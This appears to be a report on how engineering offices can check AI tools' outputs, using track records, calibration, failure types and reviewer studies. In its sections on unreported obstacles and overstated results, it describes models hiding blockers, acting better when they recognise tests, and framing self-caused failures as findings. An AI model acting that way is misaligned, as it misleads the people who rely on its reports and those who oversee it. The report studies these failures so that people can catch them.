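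In an experiment on conventional software that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. AI agents built on the same model often fail together too, according to experiments that Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. A hand calculation or a load test is therefore likely to be a more useful check than a second opinion from the same model.

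Shared failures can also be too rare to notice in testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably include no shared failure, and the estimate that assumes independence will be about a thousand times too optimistic.

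Designers can also avoid the need for near-perfect software, for example by adding a simple, separate shutdown mechanism. In 1993, guidelines for British nuclear plants did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that even intensive, expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

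### When a record applies to the next task

The 300 checked beams are evidence about the next output only if it comes from similar work. If all 300 rested on simple supports and the engineer typed in every load, the record is much weaker evidence about a continuous beam, or about a simple beam with an awkward load pattern. It is also weaker if the tool now has to read the loads from a scanned drawing. Littlewood and Strigini note that even conventional software, such as an operating system, can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another.

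An AI tool can need separate track records for closely related jobs. The two AI reviewers that Bui and Mai compared were equally good at answering questions but differed in how well they reviewed another model's answers.

The tool can also change while the work stays the same. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability stops being valid when the model, the documents it searches or the tools it uses change. They want teams to record every change to a prompt, model or workflow and retest whatever it affects. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, and a track record from before the procedure changed would not reveal the problem.

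A run of good versions is modest evidence that the next will be good. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four good versions of an AI tool, the chance that the fifth will be good is five in six, assuming it is developed in much the same way.

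An office can get better evidence by keeping a set of tasks with known answers and running each new version on them. If the tasks still resemble the office's work, 300 results without an error would restore the 1 percent limit. Safety standards have their own rules for requalifying a tool after a change.

### What an average hides

A tool may be right 98 percent of the time overall but only 80 percent on rare, critical tasks. In the example below, critical tasks make up 5 percent of the work. The last row uses the $150 check described earlier, which catches 70 percent of errors.

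| | Routine tasks | Critical tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Share right | 98.9% | 80% | 98% |
| Loss at which the check pays for itself | $20,400 | $1,070 | $10,700 |

Half the errors come from a twentieth of the work. An office that applied the overall error rate to every output would skip the check on a critical output with $5,000 at stake, although the check would prevent $700 of expected loss. It would also pay for checks on routine outputs with $15,000 at stake, even though those checks cost more than they save.

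The overall figure also depends on the mix of work. In an office where 30 percent of tasks are critical, the same tool would be right only about 93 percent of the time.

A random sample can easily miss the weakness. Among 100 outputs, about five would be critical, and the tool would have a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. Five correct results are still consistent with an error rate as high as 45 percent. To show that the error rate on critical tasks is no more than 1 percent, the office needs about 300 correct critical outputs, which would take 6,000 outputs in normal work.

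Testing the critical task deliberately is quicker, and finding a weakness takes far fewer cases than ruling one out. A tool that is right 80 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of making at least one error in 20 tries. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes audits that use earlier results to select each case and test whether performance falls below a target in any area. Some of these audits reached a statistically sound conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

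Records sorted by task also help engineers decide where to focus their checks. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) tells students to check every citation that a general-purpose model writes from memory, because earlier work found errors in 30 to 50 percent of such citations. When a tool extracts facts from a paper it has been given, Gogovi considers checking a 25 percent sample enough for most research, provided the sample covers each type of item. An engineer would want a larger sample if one wrong value could make a structure fail.

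Sorting works only for weaknesses someone has thought to look for. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next output will contain a new kind of failure. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs. If three kinds of failure have each appeared once in 500 outputs, the estimate is 3/500, or 0.6 percent.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the tester looks at the results. Ordinary limits lose their guarantee if the tester keeps looking and stops when the figure is low enough. The paper also extends the method to cases where the mix of test tasks differs from that of the real work, or where an imperfect AI judge does some of the marking.

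### Successes that nobody checked

The rule of three assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If the error rate is p and a check catches only a share d of errors, the chance that n outputs all pass is (1 − pd)^n, and the upper limit on p rises to about 3/(nd). For 300 outputs and a check that catches 70 percent of errors, the limit is 1.4 percent. If nobody checks and only one error in ten gets noticed anyway, the limit is 10 percent. An undersized beam can stand for years without showing a problem, so a structural office that only waits for complaints may have a d close to zero.

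Random audits can correct an inflated record. Suppose an office has accepted 1,000 outputs and later learned that four were wrong, so the error rate in its log is 0.4 percent. The office then picks 100 of the other 996 at random, checks them thoroughly and finds five more errors. That suggests about 50 errors among the 996, for an overall rate of about 5.4 percent. The sample is small, so the share of errors among the 996 could plausibly be from 1.6 to 11 percent, but even the low end is four times the logged rate.

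The audit has to sample outputs at random, because engineers who check only the outputs that look doubtful learn little about the ones that look fine. It also has to include cases where two tools, or a tool and its reviewer, agreed. Bui and Mai used two procedures to answer questions about 48 forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. Rechecking the five on which the procedures disagreed proved that the procedures were equally accurate, but recomputing all 48 showed that each had been right on only eight.

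An audit large enough to support an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate costs $45,000 at $150 a check, even if it finds no errors. An office that uses a tool ten times a year is better off checking each output that matters. One that uses it thousands of times can audit a sample and include a larger share of its critical outputs, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

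### Can a model's stated confidence replace a record?

Many AI models will estimate the chance that their answer is right, which could spare engineers the work of building a record. Besides calibration, the estimates need discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

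In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished code change and estimated the chance that it worked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy when newer models answered questions as agents.

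| Model | Task | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Coding | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Coding | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions | 98% | 82% |

On the coding tasks, discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58, little better than guessing. A simple statistical correction nearly eliminated GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error, but it couldn't improve the ranking, so an engineer still wouldn't know which code changes to check. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. It also raised Claude's discrimination from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the increase could be chance.

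Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even when the reasoning is sound. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models chose roughly as they should have, given their own estimates of their chances of success. But those estimates were too high, so the models were in effect applying the expected-loss rule with the wrong q.

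Some newer models do better. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and only mildly overconfident when the evidence was hard to find. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures and then attempt 87 of them. Its discrimination was 0.714, which is useful for deciding what to check first but too low for deciding what to leave unchecked.

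A small calibration error can also mean very little, as with the earlier checker that gave every output the same score. On the 398 proof problems in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2 percentage points. But a separate verifier accepted only about 2 percent of its proofs, so the model could have achieved a similarly small error by giving every proof a low score.

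Good results on one task, or for one kind of error, may not carry over to another. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an AI agent predicted how often repeating a data analysis would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the actual reruns when the data contained a real effect (0.34), and barely when they did not (0.18). *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that most earlier research on code tested confidence against whether the program worked, not whether it was secure.

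Stated confidence therefore needs its own track record. If an office finds that outputs marked 98 percent are right 82 percent of the time, it can treat them as 82 percent likely to be right until the model or the work changes. Showing that outputs meet a very high threshold takes a lot of evidence. In the earlier example with $100,000 at stake, the engineer could skip the full check only if an output was more than 99.85 percent likely to be right. By the rule of three, she would need about 2,000 checked outputs with similar scores and no errors to show that.

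## How AI tools fail on engineering tasks

To choose a check, an engineer needs to know what kinds of error a tool makes and how each kind goes unnoticed. A good set of tests, for example, can catch a faulty date calculation but not a missing feature that nobody thought to test for. The tool's error rate isn't enough to choose a check, because it only measures how often the tool goes wrong.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

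Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, in October, with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models' output satisfied an average of 65 percent of the items on Epoch's marking lists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that required judgement. Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

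Epoch's staff do research, not engineering design, so these scores can't be used as an error rate for beam design or control software. But they show why an average can mislead. If a beam design meets nine of ten requirements, an engineer still has to find the one it fails before fixing the design.

### Plausible but wrong logic

In the beam calculation with the wrong formula, all the arithmetic after the formula is correct. Code can likewise handle the usual cases correctly but get an unusual one wrong.

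SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that decide whether a code change has fixed the bug. A later project, SWE-ABS, provides stronger tests for the same reports. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 code changes by 39 AI agents that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,682 of them, or 18.6 percent. A team that treated passing the original tests as proof of success would have counted all 2,682 as correct. The percentage pools many agents, so it isn't the error rate of any one current model.

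The stronger tests also missed errors. Shen and colleagues rechecked 30 changes that had passed both sets of tests and found that three mishandled an input no test had covered.

The individual statements in a wrong answer may all be true. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had the model deepseek-chat predict the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, and labelled 1,257 factual claims in its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about the structure of the programs was wrong. The few errors concerned values that arise when a program runs, such as the length of a list. The same model then looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of functions, each a flawed function and its repaired version. It judged only 10 pairs correctly. Its statements about particular lines were still nearly always right, and most of its mistakes were oversights or bad judgements about what those lines implied.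 An engineer who spot-checked individual sentences in such an answer would find few errors and could still accept a false conclusion.

### Missing requirements

When an AI tool overlooks a requirement, there is no faulty line for a reviewer to find. Suppose the tool correctly calculates a bending moment of 90 kilonewton-metres for the floor beam and picks a shallow steel section just strong enough to carry it, but never checks how far the beam will sag. Under the full load, it could sag by about 70 millimetres. A common limit for floors is the span divided by 360, or about 17 millimetres here.

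Automatic checks can have the same gap, as the one for SysMLv2 files did. People also leave requirements out of their requests. Shen and colleagues studied 55 wrong code changes, 52 of which had failed one of the stronger tests. They used an AI model to classify whether the bug report asked for the behaviour the failed test checked. The result was yes for 6 changes, no for 32 and unclear for 14. No person confirmed these results. If they are right, either many of the tests were too strict, or the reports left out requirements the project's maintainers took for granted. A tool that works only from the written request has no way to supply those missing requirements.

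AI tools can miss an organization's unwritten conventions even when given examples of its work. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model's chart had too much information to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. A structural office also has unwritten habits, such as leaving spare capacity in a roof for future equipment, and a drawing that ignores them can look complete.

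### Invented facts and references

A tool can cite a clause that doesn't exist in a design code, or give a material strength that no supplier has published. The made-up clause or value looks real because it has the right form. Earlier work found many errors in citations that models wrote from memory, so Gogovi has students check every citation.

Newer models probably hallucinate less, meaning they make up fewer statements. Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weak spots are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression, and developers' own tests can be hard to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the technical report on GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and left out the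 number of test items. Without that number, readers can't work out how high the error rate could be, given the result.

Even a low rate of invented references adds up over a long document. If a tool invents one reference in 200, a design report with 40 references has an 18 percent chance of including at least one that doesn't exist. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two. The engineer should also confirm that the source supports the claim, because a real clause may apply to a different material or type of load.

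### Unreported obstacles

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check a frame under 12 load combinations. Two of the input files won't open, so the agent checks the other ten and reports that the frame passes. The report may be accurate for those ten, but the engineer has no reason to suspect that the other two weren't checked.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, OpenAI's newest models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the older GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI also reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which is how closely a model's conduct matches what its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

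More capable models may therefore be worse at this part of the job. The tests could also understate how much models omit in ordinary use, if models behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Engineers who use other tools can ask the agent to list everything it could not open, run or finish. They should still compare the output with the original task list, because the same agent writes the list of obstacles and could leave things out of it too. In the frame example, counting the result files would show ten instead of 12.

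### Overstated results

AI tools can overstate a result by concluding more than real data supports. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them.

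Such a mistake can greatly change a conclusion. If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly when it has room to finish, but 22 percent of runs are cut short and counted as wrong, its score falls to 0.78 × 0.9, or about 70 percent. A reader who sees only that score would think the model is less capable than it is.

Engineering simulations can fail in a similar way. A solver may stop before it reaches a stable answer, or a model of a steel joint may divide the metal into pieces too large to capture the stress near a hole, and the simulation will still output a number. Rerunning it with smaller pieces shows whether the number reflects the joint or the settings. Engineers can often explain a surprising result faster by reading the log of failed runs than by rereading the summary.

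### Units, geometry and boundary conditions

Physical calculations depend on units, dimensions and boundary conditions (how a structure's supports hold it in place), and an AI tool can easily get any of these wrong. The floor beam example shows how much each matters.

| Mistake | Maximum moment from the tool | Correct moment |
|---|---|---|
| Span entered as 5.4 metres instead of 6 | 73 kNm | 90 kNm |
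| Ends treated as rigidly fixed | 60 kNm | 90 kNm |
| Load per square metre entered as load per metre, with beams 3 metres apart | 30 kNm | 90 kNm |

The mistakes in the table all produce ordinary-looking beams, so they are harder to notice than confusing newtons with kilonewtons, a factor-of-1,000 error that usually produces an absurd beam. Each mistake also affects some results more than others. For example, treating the ends as fixed reduces the calculated moment by a third and the calculated sag by four-fifths.

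A second program given the same inputs won't reveal a mistake about whether the beam's ends are fixed or free to rotate. Confirming that the supports carry the total load wouldn't reveal it either, because each support carries 60 kilonewtons in both cases. The engineer has to go back to the drawings and check how the beam connects to the column.

Tests of current models give little evidence of how often such errors occur. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, which include hardware design, chip design and materials science but not structural, civil or geotechnical engineering. The best model scored 12 percent overall at the start of November, but that score doesn't give an error rate for any one field. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but judged it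 bad at software engineering.

GDPx, Epoch's office tasks and SWE-bench don't measure how often a current model misreads a structural drawing, applies the wrong clause of a building code or assumes a rigid connection where the building has a hinge. An office that needs those rates should measure them on its own work. One simple method is to change a single input and see whether the output changes as it should. Doubling the span of a simply supported beam under the same load per metre should multiply the moment by four and, for the same section, the sag by 16. If it doesn't, the tool has made a mistake somewhere, and the office can tell without knowing the right answer to the original problem. This method won't catch a wrongly assumed rigid connection, because the moment in a beam with fixed ends also grows with the square of the span.

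### How well AI reviewers catch errors

Many software teams now have a second AI tool review each code change before it goes into the program. Shen and colleagues tested this in November on 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original benchmark tests, but the researchers used stronger tests and a later recheck to classify 55 as wrong and 35 as right. The recheck changed 11 classifications.

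Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the bug report and the code, and could write and run tests, but they could not see the official fix, the stronger tests or any message from the agent that wrote the change.

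| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted, of 55 | Right changes rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
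| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Even at its best setting, the review let through 45 percent of the wrong changes. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review, but the results are hardly favorable to the practice.

More effort helped up to a point that varied by model. Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong changes at about $0.41 each, and raising it from medium to high caught one more for $2.30. Sonnet and Haiku still improved substantially between medium and high. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong changes and Opus at medium caught 29. Opus cost 12 times as much per review, but the sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus accepted the change with no recorded reasoning before its answer, and six of those changes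 were wrong.

About one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, 83 percent of the changes that reach the reviewer are right. Of the changes that Opus at medium effort accepts, 91 percent would be right. If investigating a false objection takes $50 of an engineer's time, the expected-loss rule favors the review when a wrong change would cost more than about $28. Nearly all of that $28 is for the engineer's time, since the review itself costs less than ten cents. But 9 percent of the accepted changes would still be wrong, which is far too many for the review to replace other checks on software that controls a crane.

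The reviewers may be better than the table suggests, because some of the stronger tests may have checked for behaviour that the bug report did not require. Of the six changes where the report clearly required the tested behaviour, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one at high effort and Haiku accepted two, but six cases are too few to give a useful rate. Excluding the 32 changes where the report did not require the tested behaviour leaves 23, of which Opus at high effort accepted 8. With only those 23, the data were no longer enough to show that high effort beat low effort for any of the models.

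The comments on an approved change are worth reading, because in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the defect and passed the change anyway. Rejections are easier to confirm than approvals. Of 232 rejections, 216 included either an input with its output or a command with its result, so an engineer could often repeat the failure in a few minutes.

### Misplaced confidence in other tools

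An AI reviewer often receives the results of other tools along with the work. These commonly include results from static analysers, which inspect code without running it. Static analysers raise alarms about safe code, and they can also report that a safety check exists when it doesn't.

In October, Liu and Gao tested how AI models respond to such mistakes. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and had models audit them with different notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

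True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the share of real flaws that deepseek-chat found by 11 points, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. After a false alarm, the model looks for the supposedly missing check and finds it, but a false assurance gives it no reason to look. Students in Skitka's flight task made a similar error when they missed events that their monitoring aid failed to announce.

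For an AI reviewer, a line such as "all members pass" is more dangerous than a false alarm, though engineers tend to worry about false alarms because they waste time. Checklists can have a similar effect. In an early trial on 30 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without any notes, but only five or six when Liu and Gao gave it the analyser's facts as a checklist, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

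Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. An instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first but did not produce the same gain on new functions. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the reviewer which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model and about half as much for a second, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

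A code change usually comes with its author's description, which can also sway a reviewer. In an experiment that Liu and Gao cite, Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers by refining the descriptions. Those were deliberate attacks, whereas an ordinary AI author isn't trying to deceive anyone. Still, Shen and colleagues kept the author's messages from their reviewers, so a team that passes them along may get worse results than those in the table. Withholding the description until the reviewer has given a first verdict takes no extra work.

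### Shared blind spots

An AI checker that catches 80 percent of errors in an office's trial on work by several authors may catch far fewer of a particular tool's errors, because the checker and the tool can share blind spots. Suppose the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the checker does as well as it did in the trial, 2 percent of the tool's outputs will still be wrong after the check. If 60 percent of the tool's errors come from shared blind spots, and the checker misses all of those and catches 80 percent of the rest, 6.8 percent will still be wrong.

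0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

0.10 × (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.068

The checker removes about a third of the errors instead of four-fifths, and nothing in its own trial would have warned the office.

The Django results show that AI reviewers can miss many of the same errors. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes. Haiku at high effort caught 5 of those 26, but would have caught about 13 if its catches had been unrelated to those of Opus. Using both reviewers would have raised the share caught from 53 percent to 62 percent, compared with about 76 percent for independent reviewers. Some of the overlap may come from changes that were counted as wrong but were acceptable, which both reviewers were right to pass. Running the same reviewer again looks even less useful, because Opus gave the same verdict every time when it repeated 20 reviews at high effort.

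Training data is one likely source of shared blind spots. Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the bug reports, without code, and asked it to write the official fixes. For 38 of 67 reports, it reproduced every changed line that it could not have copied from the report, which suggests that it had seen those fixes in training. When reviewing changes at medium effort, Opus accepted 64 percent of the wrong ones for bugs whose fixes it remembered completely, compared with 27 percent for bugs whose fixes it remembered in part. It may have approved changes that resembled the remembered fix without checking them against the report. The bugs with well-remembered fixes could also have been harder to review, so the comparison doesn't prove that memory caused the errors.

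Models may also favour their own work. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. Using a reviewing model from another developer avoids some of this bias, but the two developers may train their models on much of the same public code.

### Matching the check to the error

Each check works by comparing the output with something the tool did not produce, and the type of error determines what that should be.

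| Type of error | Why it escapes notice | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong logic | The steps read well and ordinary cases work | Tests with unusual inputs for code; an independent calculation for designs |
| Missing requirement | There is no faulty line to find | Expert reading against a list drawn from the brief, the site and the design code |
| Invented fact or reference | It has the form of a real one | Source lookup, including whether the source supports the claim |
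| Unreported obstacle | The report covers only the finished work | Lookup in the logs and output files, compared with the task list |
| Overstated result | The data are real but the explanation is wrong | A repeat of the test or simulation with different settings, and a look at the failed runs |
| Wrong units, geometry or boundary conditions | Everything after the wrong input is consistent | An independent calculation that starts from the drawings |

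The expert should write the list of requirements before reading the output, because a design that looks complete makes it harder to think of what is missing. Simulation can also expose wrong logic in a control program by running the machine through conditions the tool did not account for, but it will repeat the tool's mistakes if the engineer builds it from the tool's dimensions and supports.

The share of errors that a check catches, d in the expected-loss rule, therefore depends on the mix of errors as well as the quality of the check. Suppose half of a tool's errors are wrong logic and half are missing requirements. An independent calculation that catches 90 percent of the wrong logic and none of the missing requirements has a d of 45 percent. Making the calculation perfect would raise d only to 50 percent. Adding an expert reading that finds 60 percent of the missing requirements to the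 original calculation would raise d to 75 percent.

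## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Whatever checks an office uses, a person usually decides whether to accept the AI tool's output. It is hard to tell from ordinary work what share of the errors that person catches, because missed errors go uncounted. Researchers can measure this share by planting a known number of errors. The experiments described here tested programmers, students and members of the public, and none involved engineers checking a physical design.

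### Complex code and the "AI" label

Complex code makes it harder to reject a wrong suggestion. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of code edits that included one suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. Some developers saw simple code and others complex code. The suggestion was either correct or wrong, and it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

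Developers accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the researchers found no good evidence that complexity mattered more under one label than under the other. They think reviewers rely on the suggestion when code is complex because it takes more effort to follow and leaves them less certain. Each developer judged only one suggestion, in code they did not own, which is very different from reviewing a colleague's work every week. Still, the result is another reason to ask an AI tool for short scripts.

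*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a made-up AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly.

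The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Each label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Including the prompt with a code change takes little effort, and a reviewer who compares the prompt with the original request may notice a requirement that the author forgot to include.

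The largest of these experiments took place at Microsoft, where 447 software engineers each reviewed four short programs in October and November 2025. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) varied whether the supposed author had used AI and whether they were a junior or a principal engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how participants rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it.

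Neither fact changed how many comments the engineers left. Three of the four programs contained planted bugs, but some engineers left no comments even on those, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study. They did not report how many bugs the engineers found. Ninety-eight percent of the engineers already used AI to write code, and some may have overlooked the note, so the result may not hold in an office where AI is new or the note is more prominent.

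Earlier experiments with students did find that labels matter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 37 students accepted code changes less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. In another, 28 students who knew an AI had written the code put more effort into some of their checks and performed better. The evidence on labels is mixed. Reviewers commonly say they demand more evidence for AI-written changes, but an office shouldn't count on a label to make them find more errors.

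### Insecure code that works

Security flaws are hard for a reviewer to catch because a program can do everything its user wants and still be unsafe. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and much-cited experiment in which 33 people used an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and another 14 worked without one. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, and only 15 percent were professionals. Participants had up to two hours for tasks such as encrypting text and adding a record to a database.

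On four of the five tasks analysed, participants with the Codex-based assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who gave the assistant clear instructions, or used it for small helper functions, got more secure code from it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison group had only 14 people. Codex is also long out of date.

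Other experiments from that period had milder results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 58 students in which Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10 percent. In another, with 25 students and professionals, GitHub's Copilot assistant improved security only on complex problems.

Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers and a version of Copilot based on GPT-4o. Each developer did one of two Java tasks with Copilot and the other without it. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

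| | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connection: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Secure connection: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Gmail: working programs | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Gmail: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, either task | 0 | 0 |

Copilot made the developers faster and helped many more of them finish the harder task, but it did not make their code significantly more secure. All 44 programs for the first task omitted a check that the server's name matches its security certificate, so an attacker could have intercepted the connection. The developers knew the researchers would assess the security of their work, but only four of the 44 disagreed with the statement that they had solved the first task securely, and only seven disagreed for the second.

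These results show that people can't catch an error they don't know to look for. They don't show that Copilot made anyone careless, because developers without it left nearly all the same security flaws. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot. When the researchers later asked Copilot to improve the finished code "based on security best practices", it corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings but added only 42 percent of the missing name checks. It did not mention several of the flaws in the Gmail programs.

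GPT-4o is also well behind current tools. The evidence on newer ones comes from tests without human participants, records of real work and interviews. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), one of these tests, reports that every agent it studied, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. When asked to review their own flawed code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in about 70 percent of cases, so asking for that review is an easy way for developers to catch many of these flaws.

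*SWE-chat* (2026) examined records of real coding sessions and found that code written almost wholly by agents had about 3.8 times as many scanner-detected vulnerabilities as code written by people alone. The comparison was observational, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work people give to agents. The agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3 percent of their turns.

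A smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them code with AI assistants. It found that they now think about security mainly when reviewing code, rather than while writing it, as they used to. If that is common, review is the only chance to catch a flaw, but the developers in the Copilot experiment were poor judges of their own finished code.

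### Which tasks the tool gets wrong

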